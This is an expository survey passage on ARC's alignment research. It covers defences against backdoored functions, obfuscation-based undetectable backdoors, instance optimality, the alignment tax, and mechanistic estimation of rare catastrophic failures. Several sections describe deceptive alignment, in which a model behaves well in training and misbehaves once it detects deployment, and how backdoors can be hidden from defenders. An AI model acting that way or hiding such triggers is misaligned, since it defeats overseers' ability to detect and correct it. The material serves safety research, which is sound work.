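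*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a commentary by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on its own work, states that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. With a billion parameters, ε would have to be well below one in a billion. ARC considers this reasonable if the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, because training would then expose and remove disagreements more frequent than that.

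### Checking a decision tree

The prediction method behind that theorem takes exponential time. But if a class is efficiently learnable, a fast learner can replace that method, so the class is efficiently defendable for small enough ε. The converse is false. Christiano and colleagues describe functions that look random except for one hard-coded exception. No fast algorithm can learn them, but a defender can check whether the input is the exception. This example is contrived, and *Computational Complexity Theory*, another AISI research agenda, lists finding a natural one as an open problem.

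Decision trees come closest. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf containing the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, one input in 2ᵗ reaches a given leaf at depth t. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. The trigger reaches one leaf in f and another in f*, and the two trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves. If these leaves have depths s and t, at least a fraction 2^−(s+t) of all inputs reach both. This fraction can't exceed ε, so s + t must be at least 60.

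In f, the chance that a random input reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more is at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a million. The trigger therefore almost certainly reaches a shallow leaf in f and a deep one in f*. The defender runs the tree once on the input and flags it if the leaf is at depth 30 or more. This requires no samples or learning. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computes its output.

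### How obfuscation defeats the defender

No fast defence works for all circuits of polynomial size, which are roughly as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. It also uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that if two programs of equal length compute the same function, no efficient observer can tell their scrambled versions apart. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build this kind of obfuscation from well-studied assumptions.

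The attacker's original function is a scrambled program that uses a secret key to produce random-looking answers. After seeing the trigger x*, the attacker "punctures" the key. The punctured key still gives the right answer on every other input, but reveals nothing useful about the answer on x*. The attacker then builds the backdoored program by scrambling a program that contains the punctured key and the wrong answer for x*, so its output differs from the original's only on x*.

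To show that the defender can't tell the original program from the backdoored one, the proof compares each with a third program, which has the punctured key and the *right* answer for x*. The third program computes the same function as the original, so the scrambling hides the difference between them. It differs from the backdoored program only in the stored answer, and the punctured key doesn't help the defender find out which answer is right. Since the defender can't tell either program from the third, it does only negligibly better than a coin flip at telling the original from the backdoored program.

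With unlimited time, the defender would win because ε is far below 1/d. The information needed to win exists, but no fast method can extract it, as with small planted cliques.

### Backdoors that nobody can find in advance

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir had already shown in 2022 that an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in a model. With a secret key, the attacker can slightly change any input to trigger the backdoor. In one version, based on digital signatures, a defender who can only query the backdoored model can't find any input on which it differs from the clean model. In another, even a defender who can read the weights can't tell the two models apart.

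The defender in the 2022 paper has to judge the model before seeing a trigger, whereas Christiano and colleagues' defender is given a specific input and only has to judge that input. This is easier, and it is enough if a monitor can check each input before the model acts on it. The 2022 paper also includes a defence of this kind, which averages the model's answers over random changes to the input, much like randomised smoothing. It works only if the clean model's answers vary smoothly with the input.

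In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan describe a defender who queries a suspect model and produces a reliable answer without ever deciding whether the model has a backdoor. For example, if the correct function is linear, the defender can find its value on x by drawing a random r, querying the model on x + r and on r, and subtracting the second answer from the first. Even if x is a trigger, neither query is likely to be one. The paper gives efficient methods for functions that are close to linear or polynomial, but only for certain well-behaved distributions of inputs. If the defence had to work for every distribution, querying the suspect model would bring no real advantage, and cleaning it would be no more efficient than training a new one.

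### Is a trigger that arises in training random?

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can misbehave later. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the same work, Hilton (2024) explains the concern that current alignment training improves average behaviour well but gives no good worst-case guarantee. In the analogy, the attacker is the training process, D is the training distribution, f is an aligned model, f* is the deceptive one, and the trigger is a sign that training is over.

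ARC acknowledges that the trigger in this case depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is still in training, so it is not random. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which compares several kinds of attack and defence, notes that the attacker in Christiano and colleagues' game chooses the distribution but has no influence on the trigger. For deceptive alignment the roles should be roughly reversed, since developers choose the training data and the model's reasoning determines the trigger.

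Christiano and colleagues' proof also works if the trigger isn't perfectly random but comes from a distribution that is σ-smooth relative to D, a case they don't consider. In the example with d = 100 and ε = one in a million, the defender misses at most about 0.2% of random triggers. If some triggers can be up to 100 times as common as they are under D, the limit rises to 20%. But, as with safety tests, no σ is small enough to cover a trigger that never occurs in training.

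The voting defence also depends on newly trained copies answering correctly on the trigger. In the game they tend to, because nothing in their data favours the attacker's answer. But if ordinary training produced the deceptive model, it might produce deceptive copies too. They would all misbehave on the same input, so the vote would not reveal the problem.

Obfuscation may be less of a threat here than the theorem implies. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as a scrambled program with a punctured key, although ARC points out that trained networks are already hard to read. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a limit on backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels of training examples. A training procedure that installs such a backdoor has, in effect, learned the rule that recognises triggers, so a defender with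 as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same procedure.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker and the defender both succeeded. When finding the rule meant solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, neither did better than chance. However, the defender needs examples of triggers, and developers worried about deceptive alignment have none. A model might also recognise deployment by a rule it learned for another purpose, such as working out today's date, so it would not need labels to learn that rule as a trigger.

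Mechanistic defences look more promising. The decision-tree check needs a random trigger only to ensure that the trigger reaches a shallow leaf in the original tree, f. Even if an attacker chooses the trigger, the check catches every backdoored tree that sends it to a deep leaf. It misses a backdoor only if the trigger reaches a deep leaf in f, as a rare exception, and a shallow leaf in the backdoored tree. A deceptive model with a special mechanism for recognising deployment would be more like a backdoored tree that sends the trigger to a deep leaf.

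Extending the idea beyond trees is difficult. For formulas built from AND and OR gates, one possible check is to look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. Its output differs from a simple formula's on only one input, yet on random inputs each of its gates receives every possible combination at least one-eighth of the time. The defender would have to rewrite the formula to see the anomaly. ARC suggests changing the game instead. For example, the defender could see how the attacker built the function, as developers can when they observe training, or the attacker could choose any trigger that satisfies a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

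## What does it mean to be best on every instance?

Smoothed and semi-random models limit what the adversary can choose. Instance optimality lets the adversary choose any instance, but then compares the algorithm with its rivals on that same instance. Fagin, Lotem and Naor, in *Optimal Aggregation Algorithms for Middleware*, coined the term while studying database searches. An algorithm A is instance optimal over a class 𝓑 of rivals if it belongs to 𝓑 itself and there are constants c and c′ such that

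$$\mathrm{cost}(A,x)\ \le\ c\cdot \mathrm{cost}(B,x)+c' \quad\text{for every } B\in\mathcal{B} \text{ and every instance } x$$

The competitive ratio for paging has the same form, except that the ideal policy uses future page requests and so isn't in the same class as real policies.

Roughgarden (2014), in *The Top 10 List*, calls instance optimality the strongest possible notion of optimality and notes that many problems have no instance-optimal algorithm. Binary search, for example, finds an item in a sorted list of a million with at most 20 probes, and no method has a better worst case. But on any particular list, an algorithm that happens to check the right position first needs only one probe.

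### The Threshold Algorithm

Suppose a library has six pictures, each graded out of 10 for redness and for roundness, and a user wants the picture with the highest total. The library keeps a list for each quality, sorted from the highest grade to the lowest. A program can read down a list or look up a particular picture's grade.

| Row | Redness | Roundness | Best total so far | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
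| 1 | A, 9 | E, 9 | 12 (E) | 18 |
| 2 | B, 8 | C, 8 | 15 (B) | 16 |
| 3 | C, 6 | B, 7 | 15 (B) | 13 |
| 4 | D, 5 | F, 6 | | |
| 5 | E, 3 | A, 2 | | |
| 6 | F, 1 | D, 1 | | |

The Threshold Algorithm reads both lists one row at a time. Whenever it reaches a picture in one list, it looks up the picture's grade in the other. The threshold is the sum of the two grades in the current row. A picture it hasn't reached yet must be further down both lists, so its total can't exceed the threshold. After row 2 the best total is 15, but an unseen picture could still have 16. After row 3 the threshold is 13, so the algorithm stops and returns B without ever reaching D or F.

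Suppose a rival algorithm stops after row 2 and also returns B. If we change D's grades to 8 and 8 and place D just below B in one list and just below C in the other, the rival still returns B because it hasn't read D's grades. But D now has a total of 16, so a rival that must be correct on every database can't stop after row 2. After reading C's redness grade in row 3, it can skip the roundness grade beside it, because an unseen picture could then total at most 6 + 8 = 14.

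The general argument is similar. Suppose the deepest row a rival reads in either list is row d. Its answer must have a total at least as high as the threshold when it stopped, or changing an unseen picture would make the answer wrong. By row d, the Threshold Algorithm has seen every picture the rival saw in the lists, and its threshold is no higher than the rival's, so it stops at or before row d. It has made at most 2d reads and 2d look-ups, while the rival has made at least d reads. If reads and look-ups count equally, the Threshold Algorithm does at most four times as much work as the rival. The factor is also four if the rival has seen every picture, because it has then made at least as many reads as there are rows. Fagin and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor here. The constant c′ covers rivals that return a picture they have never seen.

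### Rivals with the answer built in

This argument assumes that rivals look up a picture only after seeing it in a list. Fagin and colleagues call any other look-up a wild guess. Imagine 2,000,001 pictures with grades of 0 or 1, listed in opposite orders, where only the picture in the middle of both lists has a 1 for both qualities. A program that reads down the lists needs more than a million reads to reach it. A rival that begins by looking up that picture needs two look-ups. This rival is still correct on every database, because it can switch to the Threshold Algorithm if the guess fails. Whatever algorithm we choose, some arrangement of the pictures makes it take over a million steps, while a rival that guesses right on that arrangement takes two. So if the class includes algorithms that make wild guesses, no algorithm is instance optimal.

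Fagin and colleagues exclude these rivals, which they say nobody would normally build. They also prove that the Threshold Algorithm is instance optimal even against wild guessers if no two pictures have the same grade in a list. A lucky guess is then not enough, because the rival still has to rule out the pictures it hasn't seen. They describe the work done by the best rival as the work needed for the shortest proof that the answer is right.

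For many problems, checking such a proof takes much less computation than finding the answer. One example is the maxima problem, which is to find which of n points in the plane no other point beats in both coordinates. Algorithms that compare coordinates need on the order of n log n comparisons in the worst case. But for any one list of points, a programmer can write a program that stores the answer. It stores the unbeaten points in order from left to right and, for every other point, the position of a point that beats it. The program can check this with 2(n − 1) comparisons, or about two million for a million points, and fall back on an ordinary method if the check fails. An instance-optimal algorithm would have to match all such programs, so it would take linear time on every list, which the n log n lower bound rules out.

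Afshani, Barbay and Chan (2015), in *Instance-Optimal Geometric Algorithms*, solve this by defining an algorithm's cost on a set of points as its running time on the worst ordering of those points. Storing a fact such as "point 17 is beaten by point 4" then doesn't help a rival, because the points may come in a different order. By this "order-oblivious" measure, a slightly modified version of Kirkpatrick and Seidel's 1985 algorithm is instance optimal. The algorithm splits the points into a left and a right half, finds the highest point in the right half, discards every point that this one beats, and repeats these steps in each half.

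Afshani and colleagues also calculate how hard each set of points is. They divide the points into groups, each of which is either a single point or fits inside a rectangle that contains only beaten positions. If the groups contain fractions p₁, p₂ and so on of the points, the difficulty H is the smallest possible value of

$$\sum_k p_k\log_2\frac{1}{p_k}$$

and the best possible running time is proportional to n(H + 1). With 1,024 points, H is 10 if no point beats another, since every point then needs its own group. If one point beats all the rest, two groups are enough and H is about 0.01. The same algorithm is therefore about 11 times faster on the second set, without anyone telling it that the set is easy.

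Another solution is to let c grow with the length of the rival's program, because a program that stores an answer has to be long. For sorting and many other problems, an algorithm can meet this weaker standard by running all possible programs in parallel. Afshani and colleagues regard this approach as hopelessly impractical.

### Knowing the map but not the distances

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the distances from a starting vertex to all the others in a graph whose edges have lengths. It also produces the vertices in order of distance. A rival that has stored this order can check it in linear time, so instance optimality is again out of reach. Haeupler, Hladík and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Optimality of Dijkstra via Beyond-Worst-Case Heaps*, whose conference version appeared in 2024, allow rivals to know the graph G but not the lengths w. An algorithm A is universally optimal if, for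 every graph,

$$\max_{w}\ \mathrm{cost}(A,G,w)\ \le\ c\cdot\min_{B}\ \max_{w}\ \mathrm{cost}(B,G,w)$$

For example, the makers of a navigation system could design a rival system for one country's road map, but they would not know tomorrow's travel times.

Dijkstra's algorithm keeps the vertices it has reached but not finished in a heap, a data structure that returns the smallest item. It repeatedly removes the nearest vertex and updates the distances of that vertex's neighbours. With a standard heap, the time to remove a vertex can grow with the logarithm of the number of vertices in the heap. Haeupler and colleagues show how this can waste time. Suppose 1,000 dead-end roads and a chain of a million vertices all begin at the start, and the whole chain is shorter than any of the dead ends. The dead ends stay in the heap while the algorithm follows the chain, so each of the million removals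 takes about 10 steps. An algorithm designed for this graph could add up the lengths along the chain, sort the dead ends separately and merge the two lists, which would take little more than a million steps instead of 10 million.

Haeupler and colleagues designed a heap in which the time to remove an item depends only on how many items have entered since that one did. The dead ends entered before almost all of the chain, so they no longer slow it down. With this heap, the running time is proportional to

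$$m+\log D$$

where m is the number of edges and D is the number of orders in which the vertices could come out, depending on the lengths. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. It has to read the edges, and k yes-or-no comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders.

The result applies only if the user wants the vertices in order of distance. In a star, where one edge leads from the start to each other vertex, the edge lengths are already the distances, but ordering the vertices still requires sorting those lengths. *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that computes the distances in time proportional to m(log n)^(2/3) for n vertices and m edges. When there are few edges, this is faster than Dijkstra's algorithm, which takes time proportional to n log n. The new algorithm first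 narrows the waiting vertices down to those that many shortest paths pass through, then handles them in batches without fully sorting them.

Others soon improved the bound. *A Faster Directed Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reduced the factor (log n)^(2/3) to roughly the square root of log n. For graphs without one-way edges, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (Gholami and Hajiaghayi, 2026) achieved an expected time proportional to m + n log log log n. With a million vertices, log n is about 20 and log log log n is about 2. These bounds leave out constant factors, which can be enormous. One algorithm in *Faster Directed SSSP on Digraphs with Random Sparse Supports* (Grishin and Zabokritskiy, 2026) runs Dijkstra's algorithm unless the graph has more than about 2⁴⁰⁹⁵ vertices, and only then uses its new search.

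So Dijkstra's algorithm is the best possible on every graph for one task, but it isn't even the best in the worst case for the slightly easier task of finding distances alone. For that easier task, Cai (2026) proves in *Beyond Distance Ordering* that a single method can match the number of additions and comparisons made by the best program for each graph, but the method may need exponential time to decide which operation to do next. Nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can come within a constant factor of the best program.

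### Competing with an unaligned benchmark

Christiano's requirement that alignment methods be competitive is also a comparison with a rival, the unaligned benchmark. His camera-watching planner is one example. The further an aligned system falls short of the benchmark, the more tempted developers will be to use the benchmark instead. Christiano doesn't compare this with instance optimality, but we can write his requirement in much the same way. For every benchmark B that developers could train, there should be an aligned version A_B such that

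$$\mathrm{cost}(A_B,x)\ \le\ c\cdot\mathrm{cost}(B,x)+c' \quad\text{for every task } x$$

Here the cost is the computing power needed to do task x to a given standard, including a share of the computing power used in training. This requirement is easier to meet than instance optimality, because each benchmark can have its own aligned version.

The factor c is the alignment tax. If c is 1.2, an aligned system costs about 20% more than the benchmark. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, the term first appears in a 2019 talk by Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. People also use the term more loosely for lost performance or a delayed release. The LessWrong entry *alignment tax* describes an extreme case in which aligning a system would destroy all its performance, so no finite c would be large enough. The entry also distinguishes two responses Christiano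 proposed, persuading developers to pay the tax and finding methods that lower it.

Theorists usually ignore constant factors, but AI developers can't. The Threshold Algorithm counts as optimal with a factor of four, but with the same factor, a company that could train an unaligned system for $1 billion would have to spend another $3 billion to train an aligned one. Christiano writes that it matters a great deal whether an aligned system costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as an unaligned one. It also matters that the bound holds for every task, not just on average. If the aligned system matches the benchmark on nine tasks and costs 11 times as much on a tenth, the average factor is only 2, but a developer who specialises in the tenth task pays 11 times as much.

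As with shortest paths, the size of the tax depends on the exact task. Dijkstra's algorithm is not the fastest when nobody needs the order. Similarly, suppose overseers require a plan and an explanation they can check, while the benchmark produces only a plan. The aligned system might produce both as efficiently as possible and still use more resources than the benchmark, and better engineering could not remove that part of the tax.

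A low alignment tax doesn't make a system safe. The benchmark satisfies the inequality with c = 1 and c′ = 0, so if it seizes control of the cameras on one task in 1,000, an exact copy has no tax and seizes control just as often. Replacing cost with harm doesn't solve the problem, because a guarantee that A does at most twice as much harm as B on every task allows A to kill 2,000 people wherever B would kill 1,000. Quantilizers also have a relative guarantee, but their baseline is usually human behaviour, which designers have some reason to think is fairly safe.

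Christiano's method therefore tests for both safety and competitiveness. A system that refuses every request is safe but not competitive, while a copy of the benchmark passes the competitiveness test and fails the safety test. Relative guarantees can contribute more directly to safety if the rival is a way of measuring harm, as random sampling is in ARC's matching sampling principle.

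## Can rare AI failures be estimated as well as sampling would, for every network?

ARC hopes to estimate how often an AI system fails by analysing its weights, without waiting for failures to appear in tests. It wants to match random sampling, which means running the system on many random inputs and counting the failures. ARC has matched or beaten sampling for several kinds of random computation, including wide neural networks with random weights. It has not done so for trained networks in general.

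The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains the aim with a simple training scheme. Developers build a detector C that labels each output of a model M as catastrophic (1) or not (0). C might be a group of AI models that investigate each output at length, so it may be too slow to run on every output after deployment. An attacker looks for the distribution D of inputs that makes

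$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[C(M(x))]$$

as large as possible, and the developers train M to make it small. This expectation is the probability of a catastrophe on D. If it is one in a billion, anyone who estimates it by sampling needs about a billion runs to see a single catastrophe.

Knowing how C and M work could greatly reduce the computation needed for the estimate. Suppose C outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about a million runs each, or 3 million total. But the estimate could be badly wrong if the conditions aren't independent. If they always occurred together, the probability of a catastrophe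 would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher.

Failures this rare matter because deployment can make them much more common. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. In terms of σ-smoothness, a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸ in testing remains at most one in a million even if deployment makes some cases up to a trillion times as common.

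### What the matching sampling principle says

ARC conjectures that analysing a network can always work at least as well as sampling. Let M_θ be a network with architecture M and weights θ, with any detector included. Its input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x, and both are strings of random bits. An estimator G receives the weights, the context, an error tolerance ε and a string π that explains the network's structure. It has to estimate the network's average output over x. The matching sampling principle is that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, such that for all weights θ there is an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε > 0:

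1. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
2. On average over random contexts, G's squared error is competitive with sampling:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

3. G is mechanistic.

The time and error limits are those of sampling. An average over 1/ε² random inputs takes 1/ε² runs, and its expected squared error is ε² times the variance of a single output. With ε = 0.01, that means 10,000 runs and an expected squared error of one ten-thousandth of the variance. Without the third condition, the principle would be trivially true, because G could sample. The principle's substance therefore depends on the meaning of "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined.

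Informally, a mechanistic estimator deduces the average output from the network's structure, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a rough analysis of a function of 100 bits predicts an average output of 0, but the function outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that are then checked. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2¹⁰⁰ because it revises the prediction only for the inputs checked. If the function does output 1 on every input, ARC believes that a short explanation for this exists, and the estimator can answer 1 when given that explanation. Not extrapolating from samples is appropriate for a model that may behave well only when it detects a test.

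The context c prevents π from containing the answer. In an earlier version without c, π could state the network's average output, much as a rival algorithm with a stored answer defeats instance optimality. A 100-bit context gives 2¹⁰⁰ different averages, far more than π can list, so π has to describe something about the network that helps estimate most of them. ARC doesn't require accuracy on every context because c could encode a complicated program, which π could not explain because it cannot depend on c.

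The circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) shows what an explanation might contain. If each bit is 1 half the time, each pair in brackets is 1 a quarter of the time. An estimator that treats the pairs as independent gets 1/16, but the right answer is 1/8 because both pairs use x₂. With an explanation that includes the shared bit, the estimator can correct its answer without running the circuit.

### Why matching isn't enough

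Some of a network's behaviour has no explanation. Suppose only the first ten bits of an input affect the output, and about 49% of their 1,024 possible settings give 1 purely by chance. The explanation can include the fact that only ten bits matter, but the estimator has to check the settings itself. If it has time to check 512, it can count the other 512 as half ones and half zeros. Its expected squared error is then about 1/8,192, a quarter of the 1/2,048 expected from 512 random samples. ARC expects many cases in which the best mechanistic estimate is only slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle is only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling.

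Matching the accuracy of sampling is of little use for rare failures. If a failure has probability p, the variance of the 0-or-1 output is about p, and the error bound allows a typical error of ε√p. With 10,000 runs and p equal to one in a billion, that is about 3 in 10 million, some 300 times the quantity being estimated. An estimator that always returned zero would meet this bound. ARC hopes that a mechanistic method that never does worse than sampling will do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones, though the principle doesn't guarantee this.

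### Random, worst-case and trained networks

ARC works on the principle in three settings, which differ in who chooses the network.

| Setting | Choice of network | Source of the explanation | The error bound averages over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance draws the weights | None needed | Networks |
| Worst-case | An adversary picks any weights | The most helpful string of the permitted length | Contexts |
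| Trained | An adversary picks a training algorithm, and chance picks its random seed | A second program builds it during training | Seeds and contexts |

The random setting is an average case in which the weights take the role of the context, so there is no fixed θ to explain. The worst-case setting is the full principle stated above. It covers every network but guarantees only that a good explanation exists, which doesn't help a developer who can't find it.

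ARC calls the version for trained networks "train and explain". For every training algorithm T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that takes at most a constant factor longer than T. E tracks training and builds π as T builds structure in the weights. The standard is intermediate because the adversary can choose any way of training a network but not the random numbers that training uses, and the estimator may concentrate its errors on a few unlucky seeds. If finding π takes as long as training, the alignment tax is 100%, which ARC considers small if it avoids catastrophe.

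The estimator doesn't have to verify that π is true. ARC thinks this check is unnecessary because the accuracy guarantee already holds on average over seeds. Verification would also be slow. ARC's version of the principle with verifiable explanations allows the estimator |θ| times as long, where |θ| is the size of the weights. For a network with a billion parameters, that is at least a billion times as long.

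### Following distributions through a network

ARC's strongest published result is for random networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple type of network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The width n is the number of neurons in a layer. The weights are drawn at random and given to the algorithm, which must estimate that particular network's average output when each input is drawn independently from a bell curve.

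The algorithm uses cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from that shape. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input distribution and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, up to some maximum order K, without ever running the network on an input.

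A small example shows why the higher orders matter. Suppose two independent inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and each goes through ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Each result has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. A neuron in the next layer subtracts one from the other, which gives mean 0 and variance 0.682, and then applies ReLU again. If we treat the difference as a bell curve, we estimate the neuron's average output as 0.329, but the true value is 0.282. The third cumulant is zero because the difference is symmetric, and including the fourth lowers the estimate to 0.313. In a wide network each neuron adds up hundreds of terms, so the sum's distribution is much closer to a bell curve and a few cumulants are enough for a good estimate.

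Wu and colleagues prove that the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width grows. To reach a squared error of order ε², sampling takes time of order n²/ε², because each run of the network takes about n² steps. Their best algorithm needs only

$$O\!\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

which is faster by a factor of n, up to constants. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, independent bell-curve weights and activation functions that are polynomials, which ReLU is not. The tolerance ε² must also be at most of order 1/n². For a width of 256, that is roughly the accuracy of 65,536 samples. With a looser tolerance, the theorem guarantees only that the basic algorithm matches sampling.

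Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks and measured the true averages by running each network on about 17 billion inputs. With width 256 and four hidden layers, their algorithms beat sampling for amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases reaching the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, they needed about a thousandth of the arithmetic, but with eight, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) notes that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

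The test closest to ARC's purpose concerned rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that the network would output 1 only when a certain value exceeded 3, and gave the third-order algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, about 1 in 570,000. It beat every method they compared it with until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

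This is a clear advance on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which tested ways to estimate how often small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, produce rare outputs. Its methods based on analysing the network's internal distributions did worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that are more likely to cause the rare output and then corrects the estimate for that bias. But transformers trained on text are much harder to analyse than MLPs with random weights, so the newer result doesn't show that the problem is any closer to being solved for language models.

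### How far the method extends

Cumulant propagation works better on wider networks and worse on deeper ones. In June 2026, ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited outsiders to improve on the method in a contest with cash prizes. Contestants could use any technique, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

The first prize round used networks with a width of 256 and 32 layers. AIcrowd, the company that ran the contest, reported in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. For the second round, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance.

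*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey of the entries that contestants chose to publish, reports that one contestant found the gain from third-order cumulant propagation fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32, where the method was also unstable. The fourth-order version needed more than 122 gigabytes of memory at that depth. Another contestant multiplied a simpler second-order estimate by 0.9921 and matched the third-order method with 1/500 of the computation. Nobody had derived that number from theory. It reduced the squared error only about threefold, whereas the error of a second-order estimate was about 40 times that of plain sampling, according to another entry. The contestants at the top of the leaderboard had published nothing, so the survey does not cover their methods. The contest is therefore evidence against ARC's current algorithms for deep networks, but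 it does not settle whether a better mechanistic algorithm exists.

ARC has also tested a stronger form of its conjecture, in which a mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling. The comparison uses cumulative squared error, the sum of the squared errors as the computing budget grows. For sampling, the squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so the total grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the total finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reported that this is false. An internal OpenAI model working with ARC found a counterexample and the disproof.

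The matching sampling principle is not refuted, because it doesn't require a strict improvement over sampling. Hilton and colleagues also achieved the speedup for several problems, such as estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula. One of their positive results, on compositions of linear operators, holds in the worst case. Linear operations are much simpler than neural networks, but worst-case results of any kind are rare in this programme.

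### From worst-case networks to average-case ones

ARC expects good explanations to exist because of its no-coincidence principle. If something happens that would be extremely unlikely by chance, there should be a structural reason for it. Mathematicians often reason this way. For example, they believe there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, because a simple calculation that treats primes as random predicts this and nobody knows of a reason for the pairs to run out.

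In 2025 ARC turned part of this principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which shuffle the possible strings of 3n bits without ever mapping two of them to the same output. Call a circuit special if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random circuit gives each of them a chance of 1 in 1,024 of producing an output that does too. We would expect about 1,024 such inputs, and the chance of finding none is around 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that a fast checking program V exists such that:

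- for every special circuit, there is an explanation of polynomial length that makes V accept the circuit;
- for 99% of random circuits, no explanation makes V accept.

V must recognise every special circuit, which is a worst-case requirement. But it may wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits, so an explanation can be much weaker than a proof.

For neural networks, ARC wants to use explanations to turn worst-case instances into average-case ones. For example, a network might have a million weights, with the second half an exact copy of the first. Independent draws would almost never produce such a network, and an estimator designed for independent weights would miss the correlations that the copying creates. But the network is a typical result of drawing 500,000 weights at random and copying them. Given the copying as an explanation, an estimator can track those correlations and treat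 everything else as random.

The explanation in this example is a compressed description of the network. *Competing with sampling* outlines a similar general strategy of finding an estimator that works without advice for every network that nobody can efficiently compress, then running it on compressed versions of the others. ARC now thinks this strategy needs changing, because a network might begin by applying a one-way function to its weights. The estimator might then need a compressed description of the function's output, which compressing the weights would not provide.

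Smoothed and semi-random models restrict what the adversary can choose, whereas ARC's plan allows any network but gives the estimator some information about how the adversary chose it. ARC doesn't make this comparison itself. The estimator may need that information, because an adversary could use indistinguishability obfuscation to hide a network's structure from anyone who sees only the finished weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by an ARC researcher, therefore proposes recording each new piece of structure as training adds it. This record would serve as the explanation that the estimator uses to calculate the probability of a catastrophe, and the developers would train the model to lower that probability.

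*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this plan to a proof by induction. Networks start with random weights, so the result for wide random networks is part of the base case. The inductive step would be a rule for updating the explanation after each step of training, which ARC doesn't have yet. According to the 2026 account, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

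### Objections from a former ARC researcher

David Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025, sceptical of its larger plans. His *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) objects, among other things, that the probability of failure on real inputs depends on how people write, which no analysis of the model's weights can determine. Suppose an AI behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability 8 in a trillion. If they always coincide, the probability is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher.

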